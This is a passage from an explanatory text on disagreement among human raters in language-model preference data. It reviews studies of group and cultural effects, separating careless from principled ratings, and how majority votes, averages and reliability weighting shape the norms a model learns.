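Such effects matter more for preference training than a constant shift does. A group that scores every email 0.19 points higher still puts the emails in the same order, as the strict expert did in the earlier example. The shift causes trouble only when developers use the scores themselves, for instance by keeping every reply rated 4 or more. But if older raters give more weight to hateful words, an older and a younger person may disagree about which of two comments is worse. The POPQUORN table shows only average shifts, so developers cannot use it to work out how often two groups would choose different replies.

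### What "44% higher" means

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on their ratings. Each person read five prompts with a language model's responses and rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotypically biased, and helpful. About three people rated each of the 1,761 pairs of prompt and response.

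Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, but Ali and colleagues counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement. If half of all people would answer "agree" about a response, a quarter "strongly agree" and a quarter "neutral", three people chosen at random would all give the same answer only 16% of the time (0.5³ + 0.25³ + 0.25³). They would disagree 84% of the time, although nobody is more than one step from "agree". The 85% figure therefore shows that unanimity is rare, but it doesn't measure how far apart people are.

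To look for group effects, Ali and colleagues reduced the scale to "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and allowed for differences between individual raters and between responses. They report that Black participants rated responses 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants, and that men rated them 18% less toxic than women. These percentages are differences in odds (odds ratios of 1.44 and 0.82), not in scores.

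The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 40% of White raters agree that a response is emotionally aware, their odds of agreeing are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.44 means the odds for Black raters are 44% higher, or 0.96, which corresponds to 49% agreeing. That is a difference of nine percentage points, but the difference depends on the starting share, since the same ratio turns 10% into 14% and 80% into 85%. The table below starts every comparison at 40% and shows all the statistically significant group effects.

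| Raters | Compared with | Judgement | Odds ratio | If 40% of the comparison group agree, the raters' share is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 51% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Conservative | Liberal | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservative | Liberal | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
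| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

(The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness. According to the detailed results, that figure belongs to sensitivity, and the one for emotional awareness is 27.1%.)

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these effects. Ali and colleagues ran 70 tests, covering 14 characteristics on each of five questions. About one result this strong would be expected by chance, but they found seven. Black and White raters gave almost the same ratings for toxicity and bias, which suggests that Black raters were not simply agreeing with everything.

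The items are a poor guide to everyday tact. Ali and colleagues chose prompts about gender, many of them from collections meant to provoke harmful answers. A model without safety training replied, sometimes under instruction to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. One user asks why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model explains why they are. Another is furious with the killer of a child, and the model lists tortures. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, so a rater could reasonably call the second reply both emotionally aware and toxic. Raters also found 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic. A group's leniency towards such replies is weak evidence of whether its members would choose W or M for someone who had missed a promotion.

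The subject matter may also explain why men and women differed here on toxicity, while POPQUORN found no gender difference on offensiveness. Many of these responses were about women. In another collection of online comments, Maurer and colleagues found a hint that women rated comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. Gender differences may appear mainly when the text is aimed at one gender.

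### Raters' own empathy

A rater's personality may matter as well as their background. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, reanalysed judgements of language models' replies to 100 personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for a loan when money is already short. About 200 people had compared replies in pairs and filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy. Wang and colleagues split them at the median score into high-empathy and low-empathy groups, then ranked nine models, all now old, by each group's choices.

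Llama-3-70B ranked fifth across all raters but first or second in the high-empathy groups, while Qwen1.5-110B ranked first or second in the low-empathy groups. In the examples that Wang and colleagues examined, Llama-3-70B spent almost half its reply acknowledging feelings before giving advice, much like a longer version of reply M. Qwen1.5-110B moved quickly to things the user could do or say, which is closer to reply P. Raters called Llama-3-70B's replies emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations and Qwen1.5-110B's in 58%.

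This difference would change what a model learns from comparisons, whereas a constant shift in scores would not. But the raters were onlookers, and the models differed in more than warmth. Llama-3-70B used fewer emotional words than any other model. Empathic raters may have responded to its acknowledgement of feelings, or to something else in its replies.

Wang and colleagues extend this explanation to countries, but their own data contradict it. Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters. They describe the British raters as more empathic and say that more empathic groups tend to rank this model lower. In their table, however, the American raters scored higher on empathy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Americans averaged 3.11 for understanding other people's perspectives and 3.18 for sharing other people's feelings, while the British averaged 2.89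 and 2.94. If empathy drove the rankings, the Americans should have ranked Qwen1.5-110B lower.

Only 26 of the raters were American, compared with 181 British. If the Americans each did as many comparisons as the other raters, they made about 160 in all, or 20 for each of the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared with a ninth. A win rate from 20 comparisons has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, enough to move a model several places in the ranking. The difference between the countries is therefore too uncertain to need an explanation.

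### The same words in another country

People may also rate a sentence differently because they understand its words differently. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 23 British and 26 American participants to interpret short remarks such as "You've been very helpful". The remarks used five modifiers, from "slightly" to "extremely". The British participants took "quite" as weaker than the Americans did and "very" as stronger, each by 0.28 standard deviations. The difference for "quite" appeared only with negative words, such as "difficult" or "exhausted". The other three modifiers showed no reliable difference.

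In a second experiment, Machino and colleagues had a narrator give the same descriptions instead of a speaker, so that nobody had a reason to be polite. British and American participants no longer differed in how they interpreted "very", but they still differed on "quite", which suggests that "quite" itself has different meanings in the two countries. In a third experiment, 40 people rated how polite the remarks were. British and American ratings were highly correlated, and the remaining differences in perceived politeness did not explain the differences in interpretation.

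These samples are small, but they suggest that raters can disagree because they understand a word differently, which a developer could easily mistake for a difference in manners. If a model tells a user "That sounds quite difficult", a British rater may hear an understatement and an American rater may hear sympathy, though both may think a kind reply should take the difficulty seriously. The developer could avoid the problem by replacing "quite".

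Translation can also change how polite a message seems. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, give the example of an American student who politely addresses a professor by first name. A faithful translation can strike a Japanese reader as slightly rude. To measure such changes, they used messages between Wikipedia editors that native speakers had rated for politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They trained a separate model to predict the ratings in each language, then compared each message's predicted politeness before and after translation. They did the same for intimacy and formality with other datasets. For Google Translate, the best system they tested, the correlation between predicted ratings before and after translation averaged 0.58 across the three qualities.

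Translated messages also clustered in the middle of the politeness scale, which ran from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.20 for messages by native Japanese writers and 0.09 for English messages translated into Japanese. Some of the lost correlation must come from errors in the models that predicted politeness. Still, the clustering is a reason for caution about the survey by Ali and colleagues, which found no significant difference between American and German participants on any question. The Germans read machine translations. A native speaker checked that the meaning was equivalent, but a translation can keep the meaning and lose some of the rudeness. Havaldar and colleagues did not test German, so we don't know whether this happened.

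In some cultures, tact follows rules that outsiders can't guess from the words. *Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often refuse what they want and offer what they don't expect to give. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger is expected to insist on paying, though most outsiders would think it gracious to thank the driver and leave.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 such scenarios with the help of a language model. They took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. 33 people responded to 30 of them: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn a language at home in a country that uses another one) and 11 non-Iranians.

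| Participants | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The gap of 40 percentage points is much larger than the American group effects, even allowing for groups of only 11. It also differs in kind, because participants produced responses instead of rating them, so the study measured their knowledge of a convention more than their preferences. Raters who don't know taarof would probably approve of the passenger who accepts the free ride, and they could agree closely with one another. An automatic politeness classifier had the same weakness, rating 84.5% of one language model's replies as at least somewhat polite when only 41.7% did what taarof required. Native speakers missed the expected behaviour in nearly a fifth of cases, so the convention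 leaves some room for personal judgement.

### Groups and individuals

People in the same group also disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings within each group that they later used for training. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, and 0.44 among Black raters. Agreement within each group would be high if raters disagreed only because their groups had different standards.

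Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ratings is explained by the text and how much by the rater's recorded characteristics. In POPQUORN's politeness ratings, the emails explained 44% of the variation and the raters' demographics 1.4%, leaving about 55% unexplained. For offensiveness, the comments explained 29% and demographics 2.9%. Across ten datasets of subjective ratings, the recorded characteristics never explained more than 10.6%, even where they included attitudes. Demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in 2012, so such information can predict answers well when a question divides people along social lines.

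By the same figures, agreement would barely improve if group effects disappeared. Krippendorff's alpha is roughly the share of variation that comes from the texts, and POPQUORN's alpha for politeness, 0.43, is close to the emails' 44% share. Removing every average difference between demographic groups would eliminate 1.4% of the variation and raise the emails' share to only about 45% (0.44 / 0.986).

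A group's average is therefore a poor guide to any one member. In POPQUORN, the average ratings of Black and Asian raters differ by 0.19 points. If each group's ratings of the same email follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen Black rater would score the email as more polite than a randomly chosen Asian rater 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Social scientists call the mistake of inferring individual traits from group averages the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) and other studies have directly tested whether demographics help to predict a particular rater's labels.

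Broad categories can hide differences as well as exaggerate them. In a collection of hate-speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues found no average effect of age. But older people gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives and higher ratings among strong liberals, and these differences can cancel out in the overall average. Effects found by adding more categories don't always appear again in a similar group of raters. When Maurer and colleagues divided the raters of another dataset into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both.

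In the promotion example, suppose that five of the ten crowd workers are under 40 and five are older. Four of the younger workers prefer W to M, but only two of the older ones do. A developer who guesses W for every worker is right six times out of ten. One who guesses W for the younger workers and M for the older ones is right seven times, so even this large difference between the groups adds only one correct guess. The difference may also be due to chance, because dividing these ten people at random into two groups of five would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

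Who is recruited could still determine what the model learns. The five younger workers would choose W by four to one, and the five older ones would choose M by three to two. In a large pool, a much smaller difference between age groups would be enough. If 54% of younger people and 46% of older people preferred W, age would barely help predict any one person's choice. Yet a majority of 1,000 younger raters would favour W about 99% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 older raters would favour M equally often.

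## Separating careless ratings from differences in norms

Four of the ten raters in the promotion example prefer M to W because they have a different sense of tact. Carelessness could produce the same split. In a second invented item, a user writes that their dog died this morning. One reply offers condolences, and the other says "At least you can get another one". Anybody who read both would choose the condolences, but only two of ten new crowd workers do read both. The other eight always click the left-hand reply to finish sooner. The website shuffles the replies, and four of the eight see the condolences on the left. Six workers therefore choose the condolences and four choose the other reply.

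The four dissenting ratings on the promotion are worth keeping, but eight of the ten ratings on the dog are useless. A developer who saw only the counts would not know this, because both items would look equally contested.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement "signal" when it comes from raters' beliefs and experience, and "noise" when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions. How much of each to expect depends on the task. Raters who count the questions in a reply should all reach the same number, so any disagreement is noise. But reasonable people will differ over whether a remark is sexist, because they have to draw on their own experience, and the same is true of tact. Some noise remains even here, so Kraus and Kroll reject the view that developers should use every rating they receive.

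Stricter instructions can raise agreement without improving the ratings. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project on television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have grouped them together.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item with an obvious answer. A rater who gets it wrong was probably not reading, but one who gets it right was either reading at that moment or lucky. Each of the eight workers who always click left has an even chance of passing a check with two options, so one check would catch about four of them. Five checks would catch nearly all of them, since each has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

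Kraus and Kroll asked 86 crowd workers whether questions on controversial subjects called for a subjective or value-based answer. Six failed the attention check. Among the 80 who passed, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). This is not surprising, because the questions were hard and two automatic filters had disagreed on them. The low agreement could reflect differences of opinion, different ideas of what "subjective" means, or lapses of attention outside the check.

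Attention checks also miss workers who hand the task to a language model, because the model will usually pass them. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) cites a study in which 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks.

### Asking the same rater again

Developers can also show a rater the same item again after a delay. If the rater gives the same answer and still disagrees with other people, carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. Much later, they scored some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original, although agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. A series of close repeats is good evidence that raters differ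 from one another in a stable way, but a single one proves little because two random scores on this scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

Unstable answers are harder to interpret. Shvets had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). Since the expert had devised the labels and placed the boundaries consistently, neither carelessness nor unfamiliarity explains the changes well. This was one reader on an unusual task, but it shows that a careful reader can change their interpretation.

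Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference training that uses a reward model.) Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' replies out of 100. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, which they sorted by hand, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same.

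| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A friendly answer to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in rating | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

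The table does not show how common each explanation is among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues started from cases with large differences. The sorting is also partly circular, because they mainly chose "no real preference" when they could not imagine a stable preference about the content. Unsurprisingly, all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category. Earlier parts of a conversation may also have affected the scores, since "You're welcome!" could deserve a lower score after bad advice.

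Ghafouri and colleagues add that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall 20%, unless many raters had only one or two pairs or the median leaves out consistent raters. The 20% is the safer figure, and it means four scores in five were reasonably stable.

### Changing the order or the wording

If a repeated item shows the replies in the same positions, the eight workers who always click left will repeat their answers and look perfectly reliable. Swapping the positions reveals these workers because they will then choose the other reply.

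| | Promotion | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| Same choice again, replies in the same order | 10 of 10 raters | 10 of 10 raters |
| Same choice again, replies in reverse order | 10 of 10 raters | 2 of 10 raters |

If the eight had instead clicked at random, about four would have repeated their choice. About six of the ten workers would then have given the same answer twice, whatever the order, and the chance of all ten doing so would be 1 in 256. A repeat in reverse order therefore separates the two items in either case. To judge a single rater, a developer needs several repeated items, because a random clicker has a 50% chance of repeating one choice but only a 3% chance of repeating five.

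Rewording an item tests whether raters respond to its meaning or its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues ran this test on three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, taken from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

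The paired prompts may not have been equivalent. One pair consists of a question about which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and a question about where the chief executive studied. Of the two reactor prompts, raters scored the more alarming one, which mentions "ignoring alarms", 15 points higher on average. They may have noticed a difference that the researchers dismissed.

Raters of tact are often supposed to judge a reply's wording. Someone who scores a reply lower after "quite difficult" replaces "really difficult" may be doing the job well. To test raters' consistency, a developer should therefore reword the instructions or the user's message and leave the replies unchanged.

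Removing inconsistent raters can also change the norms in the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since a person who gives nearly everything the top score of 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. Whatever the cause, filtering these raters for consistency leaves a stricter group, and a model trained on their ratings would probably learn a stricter norm.

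Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable answer can be reasonable to train on if it reflects a weak preference, as when somebody chooses one reply in 75% of contexts. They object to training on answers that depend on presentation or reflect no preference. They argue that inattention cannot explain all of these answers, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. This argument is incomplete, because about half of the raters who always click left would also pass a single check.

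### Comparing raters with one another

If raters agree well within each of two groups but poorly between them, the groups probably have different norms. If they agree just as poorly within the groups, as Ali and colleagues found for toxicity, then either individual raters have different norms or the ratings are noisy. Distinguishing these requires having the same raters rate some items more than once.

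Developers must not group raters by the answers under study. The six raters who chose W would agree about W even if they had all clicked at random. Developers can instead group raters by a recorded characteristic such as age. They can also group raters by their answers to half of the items and check whether the members of each group still agree with each other on the other half. The raters in the promotion example should still agree if they have a general preference for comfort or advice, but raters who click at random should not.

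Comparing raters two at a time can reveal a single person with an unusual threshold. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement about whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39% in the round when a new rater joined. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. If all three judged the same items, the new rater must have disagreed with one colleague on at least 37% of them and with the other on at least 42%. Disagreement this large could occur even if all three would have ranked the items identically from least to most stigmatising. These figures cannot show whether the new rater had misunderstood the task or was more sensitive to stigma.

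In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for patterns like this in three datasets of texts that people had labelled with emotions.

In one study, research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. The two who labelled most of the book listed the same emotion first for 42% of passages, but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Some of their disagreement thus arose because the form listed overlapping emotions as separate categories. Asking raters whether a reply is "warm" or "validating" could cause the same problem.

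The third assistant labelled only 184 passages. Its agreement with the first assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 across the whole book but 0.39 on those 184. Much of the apparent disagreement came from missing answers. The 184 passages may also have been easier, because the other two assistants agreed more on them too (0.49, compared with 0.38 overall).

In GoEmotions, a much larger dataset, most raters applied labels about as broadly as their colleagues, but a few differed greatly. Öhman and colleagues compared 76 raters with others who had judged the same texts. Half of the 76 were within roughly 0.1 labels per text of their colleagues' average, but one chose almost two more labels per text. Raters also differed in where they drew the line between particular emotions. For example, a rater might often choose anger and annoyance together but keep sadness and grief separate.

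In BRIGHTER, the third dataset, raters scored the strength of each of six emotions from 0 to 3. By Öhman and colleagues' measure, they disagreed about twice as much over whether fear was present as over whether anger was. Once raters thought an emotion was present, they disagreed about its strength to a similar degree for all six. Raters of offence might likewise differ over whether a remark is rude at all or only over how rude it is.

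Vote counts can hide all of this. Öhman and colleagues give three cases in which two of three raters choose fear and one chooses anticipation:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed emotions | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion |
| Rival readings | Fear | Fear | Anticipation |
| Missing answer | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Left blank |

They recommend keeping each rater's original answers and recording "none", "can't tell" and a blank separately, because nobody can recover these distinctions from the totals. Their analysis finds patterns in existing records and doesn't establish what caused them, but the advice doesn't depend on the cause.

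### Reading raters' reasons

A rater can read carefully and answer consistently, yet interpret the question differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. A rater who always takes it to mean "practical" will pass consistency tests. Asking raters to explain their answers, or interviewing a few of them, can reveal such differences.

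Much of the evidence on raters' reasons comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let raters choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose just one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation was between people with clear opinions. Agreement can also hide differences. According to *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), raters chose the same label but understood the text differently in about 13% of the data.

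For *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters explained their labels and later judged whether their own label and explanation made sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) counts a label as an error if the same rater later rejects the explanation. Under this rule, a rater who disagrees with everyone else but stands by their explanation has not made an error. The rule can fail because people may defend a careless answer or reject a good one on a bad day.

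Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to explain disagreement in two collections of preference data. In MultiPref, four raters compared two replies for each of about 10,000 prompts. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. They counted preferences as diverging if raters favoured different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, but each reply had at least one strong supporter in only 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively.

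The researchers then used 100 diverging pairs from each collection to develop ten categories for the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers coded another 50 pairs from each collection, with moderate agreement (kappas just under 0.6).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
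| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Style and unclear requests are the most common causes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than raters' errors.

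That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose four raters would always prefer the same reply if they read carefully, but each picks the wrong one 12% of the time. They would be unanimous on 0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴, or about 60%, of pairs and split on the other 40%. Carelessness alone could therefore produce roughly the rate of disagreement in MultiPref. None of the ten categories covers careless rating, so the coders could not have recorded it. Language models' replies usually differ in length, so a coder could plausibly attribute a split to length even if random clicking produced it. Comparing these pairs with pairs the raters agreed on would show whether differences in length are associated with disagreement.

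The coders' explanations may also differ from the raters' own. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* compared the causes of disagreement that linguists had assigned with those based on raters' explanations, and found agreement of only 0.30 (alpha). The taxonomy is best read as a list of plausible causes that a developer could test by asking raters to explain their choices.

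### Variation worth keeping

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, have the opposite worry to Ghafouri and colleagues. Researchers first treated differences between raters as noise, and later as information that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues argue that legitimate differences are worth preserving as ends in themselves (*Selbstzweck* in German), even when they don't improve performance, because they embody the plurality of human values. They compare this to a court that must issue one ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions alongside it.

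Xu and colleagues do not want to preserve ratings that result from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or technical faults. In principle, then, they could agree with Ghafouri and colleagues about every rating whose cause is known, but they differ over the many whose cause is unknown. Xu and colleagues fear that treating these as errors will erase minority views, while Ghafouri and colleagues fear that preserving them will teach the model opinions that nobody holds.

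Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that under 25% of disagreements in the two collections are pure rater error. The taxonomy cannot support that figure, because what it calls "errors" are mistakes in the replies, not in the ratings. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that error is still hard to separate from legitimate variation and that raters' explanations only partly help. Developers can keep their decisions reversible by storing every rating with the results of the checks and choosing separately which ratings to train on.

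A forced choice between replies may also exaggerate how much people disagree. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian raters read prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three replies from language models. They judged every reply separately as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. In 70% of cases, a rater accepted more than one reply. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each acceptable to at least two of the prompt's three raters, though not necessarily the same two.

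The 79% follows almost entirely from how often the raters said yes, so it is little evidence of a hidden consensus. They accepted 65% of all replies. If they had done so at random, at least two of three raters would have accepted a given reply 72% of the time, and two or more replies would have passed this test on about 80% of prompts. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that raters who accepted more replies were no less likely to side with the majority. This is a weak test, because there were only 20 raters and each rater's own vote was one of the three that decided the majority. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of care. For example, they accepted one reply about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle with career obligations, which suggests that they had read it.

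Choosing one reply over another doesn't mean rejecting the other. Xu and colleagues make the related point that raters who all call two replies equally good are agreeing with one another. In the promotion example, all ten raters put M first or second, while four put W last. Suppose the developers ask whether each reply would be acceptable, and all ten raters accept M, but the four who put W last find it patronising. W would still beat M by six to four in a direct comparison, although only M is acceptable to everyone.

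## Majority votes, averages and consensus filters

Most projects reduce the raters' answers to one label per item before training. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call majority voting the most common method. Developers can also average the scores, give some raters more weight, or drop items on which raters disagree. These methods work well if every item has one true answer, but they can remove a minority's norms from the data if raters have different ideas of tact.

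### Majority vote

In the promotion example, six raters prefer W to P and four prefer P, so a majority vote records only that W is better. The training set would contain the same entry if all ten had preferred W.

Majority voting makes sense when each item has one true answer and raters make independent mistakes. Bachmann and colleagues explain that voting theorists call this setting epistemic voting. If each rater finds the true answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three raters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the error rate falls exponentially as the number of raters grows.

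On these assumptions, a vote of six to four is good evidence. If W and P were equally likely to be the better reply before the vote, the odds in favour of W are now (0.7 / 0.3)^(6 − 4), or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. With raters who are right 90% of the time, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But ten such raters would give the true answer six votes or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a six-to-four split would be a reason to doubt the assumptions. The assumptions are false in the promotion example, where the ten raters read carefully but want different things. There is no true answer in that case, so the 84% doesn't apply.

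A majority vote is also more reliable when raters' errors are independent. In the example of the dead dog, the website shuffles the replies, so the votes of the eight workers who always click left partly cancel out, and the condolences win outright 64% of the time. If everyone saw the replies in the same order, all eight would choose the same one, and the majority would be right only half the time.

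Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority labels can also contradict one another, because two sentences containing the same phrase may receive opposite labels when different people rate them. For instance, if 60% of a large pool prefer comfort to advice and three raters are drawn at random for each item, the majority will favour comfort on about 65% of items and advice on the rest. The labels then look erratic even though every rater is consistent.

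Developers also need a rule for ties, and that rule can set a norm. Belay and colleagues describe AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages that raters labelled as hate, abuse or neutral. When four raters split evenly, its creators gave priority to "hate".

### Averages

For scores on a scale, developers often take the mean and sometimes round it. This is right if each score is the true value plus an error, and the errors average out to zero. Suppose the ten raters score the three replies from 1 to 5, in line with their rankings:

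| Reply | Each of the six | Each of the four | Most common score | Mean | Rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| M | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| P | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |

W ranks first by most common score, but M ranks first by mean. Rounding the means produces a tie at 4, a score that nobody gave W. How developers combine the scores therefore decides which manner the model learns.

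The mean favours M because it reflects how strongly people feel, and the four dislike W much more than the six dislike M. This is an advantage over a vote only if raters use the scale in the same way. If the six had given M a 3 instead of a 4, W and M would have tied at 3.8, although nobody's ranking would have changed.

### When the same people always lose

Suppose the ten raters judge 100 items, each with a comforting reply and a practical one, and every vote is six to four. If a different four people lose each time, each rater loses about 40 votes. If the same four always prefer the practical reply, they lose all 100. The vote counts are identical in both cases, so a developer who stores only the counts can't tell the cases apart.

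Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, make the same point about a fixed bloc of 51% of voters, which gets its way in every decision. They study voting rules that give a group whose members always agree a share of the decisions roughly equal to its share of the voters.

*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) describes a simple rule of this kind, proposed by the voting theorist Martin Lackner. Each person's vote has a weight of 1 / (1 + s), where s is the number of times that person has already got their way. The comforting reply wins the first item by 6 to 4. The six people who voted for it then have a weight of one half each, so the practical reply wins the second item by 4 to 3. After ten items, comfort has won six times and advice four times.

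This fairness is a drawback for labels, because the model would be trained to prefer comfort for one user and advice for the next, for no reason connected with either user. The rule works better when people can approve of several replies. All ten raters find M acceptable, so M would get everyone's weight and win every time, with no need to take turns.

When more raters label each item, a simple majority vote reflects the minority's preference less often. Suppose again that 60% of a large pool always prefer comfort and 40% always prefer advice. With one random rater per item, 40% of the labels favour advice. With three raters the share is 35%, with eleven it is 25%, and with 101 it is about 2%. Majority voting is attractive mainly because it filters out mistakes in this way, but here it filters out a norm that 40% of the pool hold.

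### Weighting raters by reliability

Some developers give more weight to raters they consider reliable. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) uses a weighted average for yes-or-no questions:

score = total reliability of the raters who said yes / total reliability of all who answered

The difficulty is to measure reliability without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, in which nobody may know a patient's true response. Applied to labels, it works like this:

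1. Start with provisional labels, such as majority votes.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the provisional label is right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels settle.

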